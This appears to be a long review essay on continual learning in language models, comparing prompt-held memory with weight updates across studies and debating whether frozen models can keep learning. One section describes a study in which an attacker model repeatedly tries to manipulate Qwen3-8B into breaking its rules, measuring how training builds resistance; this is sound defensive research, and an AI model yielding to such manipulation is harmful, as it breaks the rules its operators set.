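Condensed lessons are still text, which the model has to convert into keys and values with its fixed weights. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) skips that conversion by training a prefix of a few dozen to a few hundred keys and values directly at every layer of a frozen model. The prefix is trained by ordinary next-token prediction on worked solutions.

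On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best ordinary prompt and used 90% less computation per answer. Adding examples to the ordinary prompt made its results worse, but the prefix kept improving as its training data grew. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, a model scored 41.92% with a trained prefix, more than it did after LoRA training or full fine-tuning on the same data. On AIME problems, the model with the prefix scored about 13%, the same as the untrained model, and training the weights lowered the score to about 10%.

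The GSM8K result shows that the frozen weights could solve far more problems than they did with any of the tested prompts. So at least part of the limit on ordinary prompting came from the context rather than the weights, but this conclusion needs some care.

The prefix learned from far more material than a prompt could hold. It was trained on about 400,000 problems, while the 4,096-token window of the model, LLaMA-2 from 2023, fits perhaps a couple of dozen worked solutions. With little data, the prefix only matched or somewhat exceeded ordinary prompting. The gap became large as the data outgrew the prompt, so part of it reflects the amount of experience rather than the way that experience was written. The gap might have been smaller with a newer model that has a million-token window.

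Gradient descent alone wasn't enough either. Gupta and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains vectors only at the model's input and lets the frozen layers process them like words, but the gains were modest. Larger gains seem to depend on the freedom to set keys and values at every layer. In an analysis of the school mathematics model, 70% to 90% of the prefix's strength lay in directions that the model's own values hardly used, so there may be no text that produces the same vectors. If so, the experiment shows that a frozen network can do more with a better context, but not that a person or an agent could write that context in words.

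The paper's theory compares prefixes with LoRA adapters. In a single attention layer, m prefix vectors can add at most m new directions to the values, while an adapter can add at most as many as its rank, or fewer if the input varies in fewer directions. A prefix of 256 vectors can therefore add more directions than an adapter of rank 32, and a prefix of 16 vectors can add fewer. Training is not guaranteed to find what a prefix could express.

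The win on GPQA-Diamond is less certain than the one on GSM8K. The test has 198 questions, so 41.92% is 83 correct answers, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Gupta and colleagues describe the lead over full fine-tuning as about 11%, which amounts to eight questions if the figure is relative. The AIME result has at least two possible explanations. The researchers removed all solutions longer than 4,096 tokens from the training data, which may have left out the kind of reasoning that competition problems need. It is also possible that a 7-billion-parameter model can't solve many of these problems, however its context is written.

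The prefix also did not learn from trial and error. It was trained on solutions from people or other models, and it stayed fixed after training. To learn from its own attempts with this method, an agent would have to run gradient descent on them.

### How the plateau moves

A better model can level off much later on the same task. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each move does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and can apply what it learns to later levels of the same game. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

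The games test in-context learning, because the rules are not in the prompt and the weights don't change during play. But the score rose from under 1% to 79% across different models, and eight months of training changed more than their ability to learn from a record of play. The newer models may read the grid more accurately, plan further ahead, or start with better guesses about how puzzle games usually work. Developers may also have trained them on similar games. Any of these would raise the score even if the model learned no more from each action than before.

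Newer models don't always do better, either. Zhao and colleagues ran three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash in the same harness. With one submission per level, version 3.6 passed 21.0% of the levels, 3.7 passed 25.3% and 3.8 passed 21.2%.

Experiments that keep the model the same and change only what stays in its context give better evidence about in-context learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports such a test with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, compaction, shortened a long history so that play could continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Getting stuck early in that game therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability to play it,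 since the cause may be that its earlier reasoning was no longer in context.

The foundation then measured the same kind of change itself. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, its reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, with compaction for long games. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

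| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only notes, the model did better the more it reasoned, but even at maximum effort it scored 36 points lower than when it kept its reasoning. The weights were the same in both columns, so training can't explain the gap. The gap also can't be attributed only to learning from results, because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the same plan again at every move. The right-hand column is flat because the scores are already close to the maximum, so these games can no longer show whether a model would keep improving.

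One could compare the March and November models by having each play the later levels of a game twice, once with its record of the earlier levels and once without. If the newer models scored higher by the same amount in both runs, they would be better players, but in-context learning would have improved only if the gap between the two runs had grown. The games would have to be hard enough that neither run scored close to 100%.

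## The same experience put into the prompt and into the weights

Suppose two copies of the date agent have written the same three programs and seen the same test results. Before the next task, one copy reads the record and the other trains on it. A fair comparison requires the same model, the same feedback, and the same tasks in the same order. The order matters because an agent that meets the simplest task first can build on it in later ones. The feedback matters because, if one copy reads the test log and the other trains only on the score, the result doesn't show which route is better.

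Compute is harder to equalise because the number of tasks that follow determines which copy uses more. Researchers usually equalise the number of attempts instead, though some experiments don't do this either.

### Fifteen versions of one agent

Mirtaheri and colleagues came closest to these conditions in an experiment published in November 2026. Their agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and worked through 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bug reports for the Python library xarray, 21 file-management jobs in a simulation of everyday apps (AppWorld), 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. Each agent went through each environment's tasks in five random orders. Its score on a task came from 16 attempts made before it had learned anything from that task.

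Some versions of the agent kept old attempts in the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens, under one of four memory rules. The rules kept either the best attempt from every round or only successes, and when the space was full, they either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. Other versions used GRPO or self-distillation to train a small LoRA adapter that persisted from task to task. Eight versions combined a memory rule with training, and one used neither.

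In self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. After an attempt, a second copy of the model reads the same prompt plus something the first copy lacked, such as a successful attempt from the same round or the feedback on a failure. This teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and computes, for each token, the probabilities it would have given. Training then reduces the gap between the two,

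KL = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. At the point where the date program fixes the order of day and month, the student might give "day first" a probability of 30%, while the teacher, which has read the test log, gives it 80%. The gap is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58, and it would be zero if the two agreed. GRPO has only one number for the whole attempt, whereas self-distillation has a target for every token. But the target is only as good as the model's use of the feedback in its prompt.

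The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The memory rows use the rule with the highest mean, which kept only successes and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| Agent | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
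| Memory | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Memory and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Memory and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Putting the record in the prompt raised the mean by about 21 points, and GRPO raised it by about 8. Using both gave the highest score, but the 2.2-point average lead over the record alone is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The combination was ahead in four of the five orders. GRPO also raised the mean under all four of the other memory rules, which is better evidence that it adds something. It helped most with the weakest rule, which kept failures too and stopped adding attempts when the space was full. Under that rule, GRPO raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the score in all 20 pairings of environment and order.

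On the database tasks, the longest of the four streams, GRPO alone and the best memory rule alone were effectively tied. GRPO scored 0.4 points higher, which is less than the standard error of either score. It drew level mainly because the memory rules helped much less than usual. The best rule gained about 4 points, compared with at least 20 in each of the other environments, while GRPO's gain of 4.6 points was within its usual range. One possible reason is that the memory ran out of space, since the rules that kept failures held only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end. But on xarray the same rules held only three to six of 21 earlier tasks and still beat GRPO by at least 13 points.

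The experiment probably understates what weight updates can do. GRPO changed only a small adapter and took eight training steps per task, for a total of 168 steps before the last xarray task and 344 before the last database task. Averaging over the whole stream also favours fast learners, because an advantage that grows steadily from 0 to 20 points averages only 10. On two longer streams, with 32 bug reports and 64 database tasks, GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the memory's score, but Mirtaheri and colleagues ran each stream in only one order.

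The amount of practice also differed. The self-distillation agents made 48 attempts at each task and took three training steps, while all the others made 32 attempts. Few deployed agents could try the same job 32 times and receive a grade each time. All of these results come from one model with 9 billion parameters and its reasoning mode switched off.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that with a record in the prompt, the agent searched the code less, looked around the laboratory less, and almost stopped reading the apps' documentation. In one laboratory task, the agent had to measure a substance and put it in the right box. The agent with memory succeeded in all 16 attempts and looked around an average of 1.9 times per attempt. The agent with only GRPO succeeded in five attempts and looked around an average of 5.1 times per attempt.

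The agent also skipped steps it still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In one app task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, so each roommate owed $29.75. In one attempt, the agent with memory read the bill correctly, but asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted its work without checking. The agent with memory that was also trained with GRPO asked for the right amount and read back its requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for memory alone.

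More generally, adding GRPO kept the number of lookups low and restored some of the checks, probably because GRPO trains on attempts made with the record in the prompt. If the record leads the model to take a shortcut that often fails, those attempts receive less reward and the shortcut becomes less likely. The self-distillation teacher depends on its own context, so it may also skip checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

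The checks may not have caused the higher scores. In the bill task, the agent with GRPO inspected the final state in only seven of its 16 successful attempts. In one database task, the agent with memory and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and passed twice, while the agent with memory and self-distillation never ran one and passed six times. An experiment that forced or blocked the checks would show how much they matter.

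At the end of one task order, Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the combined agents' adapters and memories separately. On xarray, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone, and 23.6% with the memory alone. The agent had seen all these tasks before, so the figures may reflect memorised solutions, but they show that part of the improvement remained without the memory. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model, perhaps because it had been trained with the memory always present.

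Memories can also hurt performance outside the environment they came from. Records from each of the other three environments improved the agents' work on xarray but made them worse at the app tasks.

### How GEPA and ACE rewrite a prompt

Raw attempts are only one way to put experience into a prompt. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method mentioned earlier, keeps a pool of candidate prompts and in each round tries one on a few training tasks. A model then reads the transcripts, scores and written feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. The new version enters the pool only if it does better than the old one on the same tasks.

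GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite by sampling from those that score best on at least one task in a separate selection set. If one prompt for handling dates does best on dates with slashes and another on dates with written-out months, both can stay in the pool. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt so far.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with GRPO on six tests using Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised the average score from 45.2% to 48.9% with 24,000 attempts per test, while GEPA raised it to 54.9% with about 1,800 to 7,100. But GEPA could read error messages and explanations, while GRPO received only scores. GRPO also gained only one point on one test and lost a point on another, so its training may not have been very effective.

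Most of GEPA's lead came from two tests that require searching several documents for connected facts. For one of them, GEPA wrote a prompt telling the model to search for the missing connection instead of repeating the original question. A model can follow such advice as soon as it reads it. On competition mathematics, where a few sentences of advice probably help less, GRPO scored 38% to GEPA's 32%. Prompts can also work with other models, whereas a LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained for. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini by 9 points.

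Repeated rewriting can also erase useful information from a prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, with an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

The paper's method, ACE, stores each lesson as a separate entry with counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. One model call draws lessons from an attempt, another proposes new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single step can erase everything. On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4% and a prompt full of solved examples reached 46.0%. But ACE depends on good feedback. When it learned to label entries in financial reports as it went along, accuracy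 rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if it was given the correct answers as feedback and fell to 67.3% if it wasn't.

ACE did much worse in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark of long task sequences. With GPT-5.4, it achieved 8.6% of the possible improvement at about $63 per run, while keeping the full history achieved 20.1% for less than a third of the price. The two results may be compatible, since Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with solved examples, not with the agent's full history. The benchmark didn't test weight updates, so it can't show which route is better. With the prompt alone, even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, achieved only 25.4% of the possible improvement.

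### Subjects, facts and years in sequence

An agent that moves on to new work also has to keep what it learned before. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in stages and tested it on every stage after each one. They measure the effect on earlier stages as

backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after that stage)

so a negative value means forgetting. If accuracy on financial questions is 60% after the finance stage and 45% at the end, that stage contributes −15 points.

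The first sequence went from tool use to finance to biology, with 500 training examples in each stage. GEPA lost nearly all of its gain on finance, and ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. In each stage, the prompt was scored only on the current subject, so nothing stopped a rewrite from discarding advice from earlier stages.

Self-distillation preserved more of the model's earlier performance. The version used here, SDFT, uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the new weights back toward the old behaviour. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

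Harrington and colleagues found that a method called SDPO also retained its gains fairly well. They describe it as a sequential form of direct preference optimisation, the method that PAPRIKA used. Training compares answers written by the model from the previous stage, and no teacher reads the feedback. This is a different method from the SDPO of Mirtaheri and colleagues, but both papers cite the same source for the name, so the good result in one and the poor result in the other can easily look like a contradiction.

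The second sequence tested changed facts, taken from monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model had to learn the new facts without losing those that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did best among the weight updates, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model. SDFT had looked stable earlier, but its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

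Much of that damage was probably an artefact of the test. Many Wikipedia edits change only the format of an entry, and the scoring gave no credit for partly right answers. Harrington and colleagues removed the doubtful edits, gave partial credit, and ran the experiment again. With SDFT, the model then kept the unchanged facts but didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and the preference method both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This gain is small and comes from a single run, and GRPO's earlier advantage over the preference method disappeared.

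In the third sequence, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years. Share prices depend on much that is not in the report, so good analyses often go unrewarded while GRPO reinforces lucky guesses. GEPA and ACE also did poorly on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but each year had only 50 test reports, so the standard error is about 7 points when only one future year remains.

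A final experiment tested models on chains of linked steps in web apps. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's from zero to 40%. These results don't show which method works better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one trained on a stronger model's successes instead of its own experience.

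### Invented facts and hostile users

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied a simpler kind of experience, in which the model only had to learn facts. They invented statements that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not already know, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model either read the statements in its prompt or was trained on them, then had to draw conclusions such as that glon are less dangerous than femp.

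The model generally did better with the experience in its prompt than after training on it. In one test, it saw descriptions of fictional celebrities only with the name first, then had to name the person from the description. It was almost always right when the descriptions were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model kept choosing other names that had been correct completions during training. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories, and it nearly disappeared for categories the model had learned only one fact about.

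When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the reversals and other conclusions, then added them to the training data, fine-tuning matched putting the material in the prompt and sometimes did better. The weights could therefore hold the knowledge in a usable form, but training on the original sentences alone did not achieve this. The experiment involved no trial and error, so it applies more directly to facts an agent has noted than to skills it has practised.

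Weight updates showed their clearest advantage in a test of resistance to manipulation. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of rules to follow, while another model, playing the user, had up to three tries to make it break them and adapted after each one. Qwen3-8B went through 100 such scenarios once. GRPO could not be used because it needs a group of attempts at the same situation, and a deployed agent usually gets only one.

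| Method | Success on later scenarios | Final success on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | n/a | 27.2% |
| Feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (training on scores) | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO (training on scores) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (training on written feedback) | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final score includes scenarios on which the model had already trained, so success on later scenarios is the fairer measure. On those, self-distillation still scores more than twice as high as putting the experience in the prompt. But Mirtaheri and colleagues tested almost the same procedure, which they call SDPO, and it did slightly worse than no learning at all.

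Fallah and colleagues suggest that feedback in the prompt failed because the attacker needs to find only one broken rule, while the defender must keep every rule, and each scenario combines them differently. The prompt was also limited to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of the space Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed, and it left out the defender's own earlier replies. It contained a long series of attacks with comments on how each turned out, which may be poor material for a model that tends to copy what it reads.

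They also report that the prompt version forgot roughly twice as much as self-distillation, 8.9 points compared with 4.2. They measure forgetting for each group of scenarios by subtracting the final score from the best score reached since the agent worked on that group. The result can never be negative, so random ups and downs count as forgetting. Because the prompt version had hardly improved, much of its 8.9 points may be noise.

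### Why the results differ

No two of these experiments asked quite the same question.

| Experiment | What there was to learn | Practice | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | How a particular code library, set of apps, laboratory or database works | 21 to 44 tasks, mostly 32 attempts each | Prompt, with a small further gain from GRPO |
| Agrawal and colleagues | How to do one type of task | About 1,800 to 7,100 attempts for the prompt, 24,000 for the weights | Prompt in five of six tests |
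| Lampinen and colleagues | Invented facts | Up to 3,600 examples | Prompt, unless the training text also contained the conclusions |
| Harrington and colleagues | Three subjects, changed facts, weak signals in company reports | About 500 examples per stage | Depends on what changes |
| Fallah and colleagues | Keeping rules under attack | 100 scenarios, once each | Weights |

Whether experience helps more in the prompt or in the weights probably depends most on what the tasks have in common. If an earlier attempt shows which function moves a file, the agent can copy the call, and one example is enough. Putting experience into the prompt worked well wherever the experience contained reusable information like this. An agent learning to resist manipulation has little to copy, because the next attack uses new words against new rules. The model has to change how it responds to a whole class of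 messages, which training can do by shifting the same probabilities a little after every scenario. This explanation is an inference from comparing the experiments, since none of them varied how much reusable information the tasks contained.

The length of the stream should matter too, because a prompt fills up while training can continue, but the evidence for this is thin. The database stream was the longest of the main four and the only one where GRPO matched the record, but the small benefit from the record explains that result better than length does. Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates did better after only 100 scenarios. All these streams are short compared with the months of work a deployed agent might do, and no experiment has tested both methods for that long.

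A change in the environment causes trouble for both routes. Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and changed formats halfway through a series of database questions, and agents often kept their earlier beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. When the prompt holds the full history, it contains both the old and new descriptions of the database, and the model has to work out which still applies. GPT-5.4 with its full history improved within each version of a task, but showed almost no benefit on the first question after a switch. Training has to overwrite the old belief, and the methods that best preserved old knowledge in the Wikipedia test were slow to do so. Someone can correct a line in a notes file in seconds, so when a single fact is known to have changed, the prompt has a practical advantage that these averages don't measure.

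The largest contradiction, between the two results for self-distillation, may come from how much training reused each attempt. Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 training steps. When they made it available for only one, self-distillation ended at 45.3% instead of 75.2%, and REINFORCE++ ended at 31.2%, barely above the untrained model. More reuse did not always help, since REINFORCE++ improved as the limit rose to 25 steps but collapsed at 50. Mirtaheri and colleagues' version of self-distillation used each attempt for a single step. The two studies also used different tasks and feedback, so reuse may be only part of the reason. But the same 100 scenarios produced gains from small to very large depending on the amount of reuse, so a weak result for weight updates may reflect cautious training settings as much as a limit on learning in the weights.

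## Whether a frozen model could go on learning from its context alone

The longest streams in these experiments had about a hundred tasks, but a person can keep learning a profession for decades. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Researchers disagree about whether a model could keep improving this way with fixed weights and only a growing record in its prompt.

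### The argument that it could not

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a frozen model cannot learn in this open-ended way. Byrnes's examples of systems that can are deep Q-networks and AlphaZero. A deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the score in 2013, starts with random weights and ends up playing well without seeing an expert play. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In both, learning changes the weights, and later learning builds on those changes. People also build new ideas on earlier ones, and Byrnes doubts that any set of notes could give a 15-year-old the ability of someone who has spent 20 years in a field.

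Notes and longer prompts help a model keep track of information, but Byrnes thinks knowledge also includes new ways of understanding a subject. In one of his examples, a man from 30,000 BC receives a database of facts from a thousand textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser sensor. He can look up the safe energy of a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database became useful to him.

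Language models learn much of what they can do by predicting text that people wrote, so they might also have learned to imitate how people learn. Byrnes tests this idea with a thought experiment. A transformer is trained to predict each move a deep Q-network makes over a million moves of the game Breakout, from its first random attempts to skilled play. This is Algorithm Distillation on a much larger scale. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays ten million more moves with all of them in its context. The Q-network would keep finding better strategies over those moves, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

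His reason is practical. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would find the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. But training a transformer can find only functions that its architecture can compute with fixed weights, and it tends to find the one that best matches the recorded moves. Byrnes doesn't expect this function to contain a second learning algorithm, with its own network and update rule, that works correctly for millions of steps.

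On this view, a language model can imitate a person who knows introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because its training data contains the writing of many such people. It can't imitate the process of learning the subject, at least not well enough to spend years developing a field nobody has written about. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that keeps running gradient descent on its own experience, because that system's weights change.

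A reader of the argument added that the number of layers limits how many learning steps, each depending on the one before, can fit into one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output). A million such steps would not fit, however long the context is.

### Learning linear algebra from the prompt

Suppose developers removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The model could look up the definition of a matrix product and probably copy a worked example with new numbers, but Byrnes would not expect it to use the subject fluently or develop it further. He thinks a model can use a set of connected concepts well only if training has already built nearly all of them into its weights through many correct uses.

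The experiment would be expensive because the model would have to be trained without any linear algebra, which appears throughout physics, statistics and computer code. Researchers could instead use a small model or an invented branch of mathematics. Existing tests of this kind cover much less than a whole field. In *MatheMagic*, GPT-5 learned one altered rule of mathematics from examples in its prompt.

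If the frozen model failed, that alone would not show that the prompt is worse than the weights. Students don't become fluent by reading a textbook once, so the model should also do exercises and see corrections in its context. A second copy should train on the same textbooks and exercises. It might fail as well, since Lampinen and colleagues found that models usually drew better conclusions from invented facts in the prompt than from training on the same sentences. If both copies failed, the problem would be too little practice or a poor way of practising.

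### Written reasoning and the limit on serial steps

The depth limit applies to one forward pass, but a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes. Each pass can use the text from earlier ones, so a model with 100 layers that writes a million tokens can perform up to 100 million layer computations in sequence. Written reasoning therefore removes the limit as the reader stated it.

Byrnes says the argument stays the same if the model makes 10,000 forward passes with written reasoning instead of one. His main objection is that training won't produce a network that runs another large learning algorithm, and that extra steps don't provide one.

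Text also carries little information per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. Writing out a network with a billion 16-bit weights would take nearly a billion tokens, so a model can't simulate such a network learning by writing down all the network's weights after every update. It could instead write short explanations of what it has learned, as mathematicians do in papers. Whether those explanations are enough depends on how well the frozen model can use an idea that exists only in text. The linear algebra experiment would test this.

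### Stored keys and values as a second set of weights

Another reply is that the context changes the model's computation much as new weights would. Dherin and colleagues' identity shows this for a single transformer block. The stored state can also be very large. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token in its context, or about 8.6 billion for a full window of 131,072 tokens, which is slightly more than its number of weights.

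Those numbers are less flexible than weights, because the model doesn't revise them after computing them. If an early conclusion turns out to be wrong, the model has to write a correction and attend to it more than to the original, whereas a weight update can change the old belief directly.

In the discussion with Byrnes, readers suggested recurrent networks, which rewrite their hidden state as they read. Byrnes agreed that a network with a billion numbers in its hidden state could in principle imitate a billion changing weights. He doubts that training would ever find such a network, or that the network could run without many orders of magnitude more computation than the learner it imitates. A proof that suitable weights exist would not settle this part of the dispute, which is about what training can find.

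Long contexts also reduce how much text a processor can generate. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) estimates that one H100 processor running an 8-billion-parameter Llama can produce about 10,000 tokens per second across its users if each has 1,024 tokens in context, but about 130 if each has 128,000. The stored keys and values account for almost all of this 77-fold reduction. The code of NumPy, a widely used Python library, comes to 9.3 million tokens, far more than either context length.

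Some researchers propose replacing the growing store with a small network that trains itself while the model reads, so that memory stays the same size. This might make lifelong learning practical, but it would not refute Byrnes, because part of the system would be learning by changing its weights.

### Training a model to keep learning

Byrnes also rejects the argument that reinforcement learning could select for the missing ability. According to that argument, if an episode lasts for weeks, a model that learns during it will earn more reward than one that doesn't, so training should favour whatever makes such learning possible. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would discover in millions of steps is to run it, with real changes to its weights.

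The older experiments give both sides some support. Meta-reinforcement learning produced frozen networks that learn from reward, but Duan and colleagues' maze agent stopped improving after the two episodes it had trained for. One reader of Byrnes's argument trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB, a rule for choosing between uncertain options, over 50 choices, and the frozen network kept learning until the hundredth choice. But UCB needs only a count and an average for each option, so with ten options it only has to store 20 numbers. To imitate Q-learning on Atari in the same way, a network would have to keep track of the Q-network's more than a million weights.

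Another reader pointed to agents that were trained to imitate a standard algorithm's learning history on altered versions of one control task, and then improved on different tasks with their weights fixed. Byrnes objected that the student agent might have seen the teacher algorithm play well and remembered how. He proposed training the student on a recording that stops before the teacher has finished learning, then checking whether the student, in the same environment, goes on to beat the best play it was shown. The reader agreed that the graph they were discussing didn't show whether it would.

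This is a good test because a student can't pass it just by copying the teacher's best play. A student that passed would have learned something about how to improve. How far it improved would also matter, because doing slightly better than the recording is much easier than continuing to improve for millions of steps. If a small network failed, that would be weak evidence that a model thousands of times larger would fail too.

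### How much work needs new concepts

Byrnes aims part of his argument at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had suggested making context windows longer. As Byrnes reads him, Amodei thinks it at least possible that longer context alone would provide the continual learning needed for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for a large number of AI systems with expert abilities.

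Byrnes imagines sealing such a population off for the equivalent of 100 years. He argues that human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but frozen models with long contexts would not. He sees much less difference over one minute, because people can't build many new concepts in a minute either. Most paid work falls between these extremes, so Amodei could be right about much of it even if Byrnes is right about the 100-year case.

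One reader objected that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out a frozen model doing eight hours of work on an unfamiliar program, because such work involves some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, roughly a century of reading without a break, could do it by recombining what they already knew. This reply defends the argument but makes it harder to test, because researchers can explain any success as recombination unless they decide in advance what counts as a new concept. Byrnes also concedes by this reply that a frozen model can do much skilled work.

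*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on agents that keep notes, predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make learning from context quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But irrelevant notes can still distract a model. The essay describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up one from the start of its context, while Claude ignored it. Choosing what to write down is also difficult because, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to organise the agent's memory and correct mistakes.

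Gwern's bibliography *'continual learning' directory* lists a 2025 essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" and gave it as a reason to doubt that human-level AI was close. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published in November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

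That forecast doesn't require a frozen model to learn indefinitely. A model that is good at AI research can help train its successor, and the successor's weights can contain what the older model discovered. Each model could stop learning on release while the series kept improving.

### What the mathematics of late 2026 adds

Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. Mathematical results from late 2026 make it harder to dismiss models' ability to invent. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems and is central to that field. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse", the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely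 new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These proofs show that AI can create new mathematical objects and long chains of results that depend on one another. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn a new field from context, because the models had already trained on much of the relevant mathematics. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a closed group of models did not produce that work.

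It is not publicly known whether the weights stayed fixed during work on the proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "New Math from OpenAI" that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That suggests ordinary use of a fixed model but doesn't establish it, since a system can train on a problem before answering. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this in 2024, when it trained on variations of olympiad problems while trying to solve them.

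A stronger test would be to give a model with fixed weights one long project and track the concepts it invents. If the model used an early concept to invent a later one, and failed to do so when the early one was missing from its context, it would be building on what it had learned in context. The proofs alone don't show whether this happened.

### Moving what the context taught into the weights

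*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes context and weights as two disconnected memory systems. It compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation but won't remember it the next day. Several methods are meant to connect the two by training the weights on what the model learned from its context.

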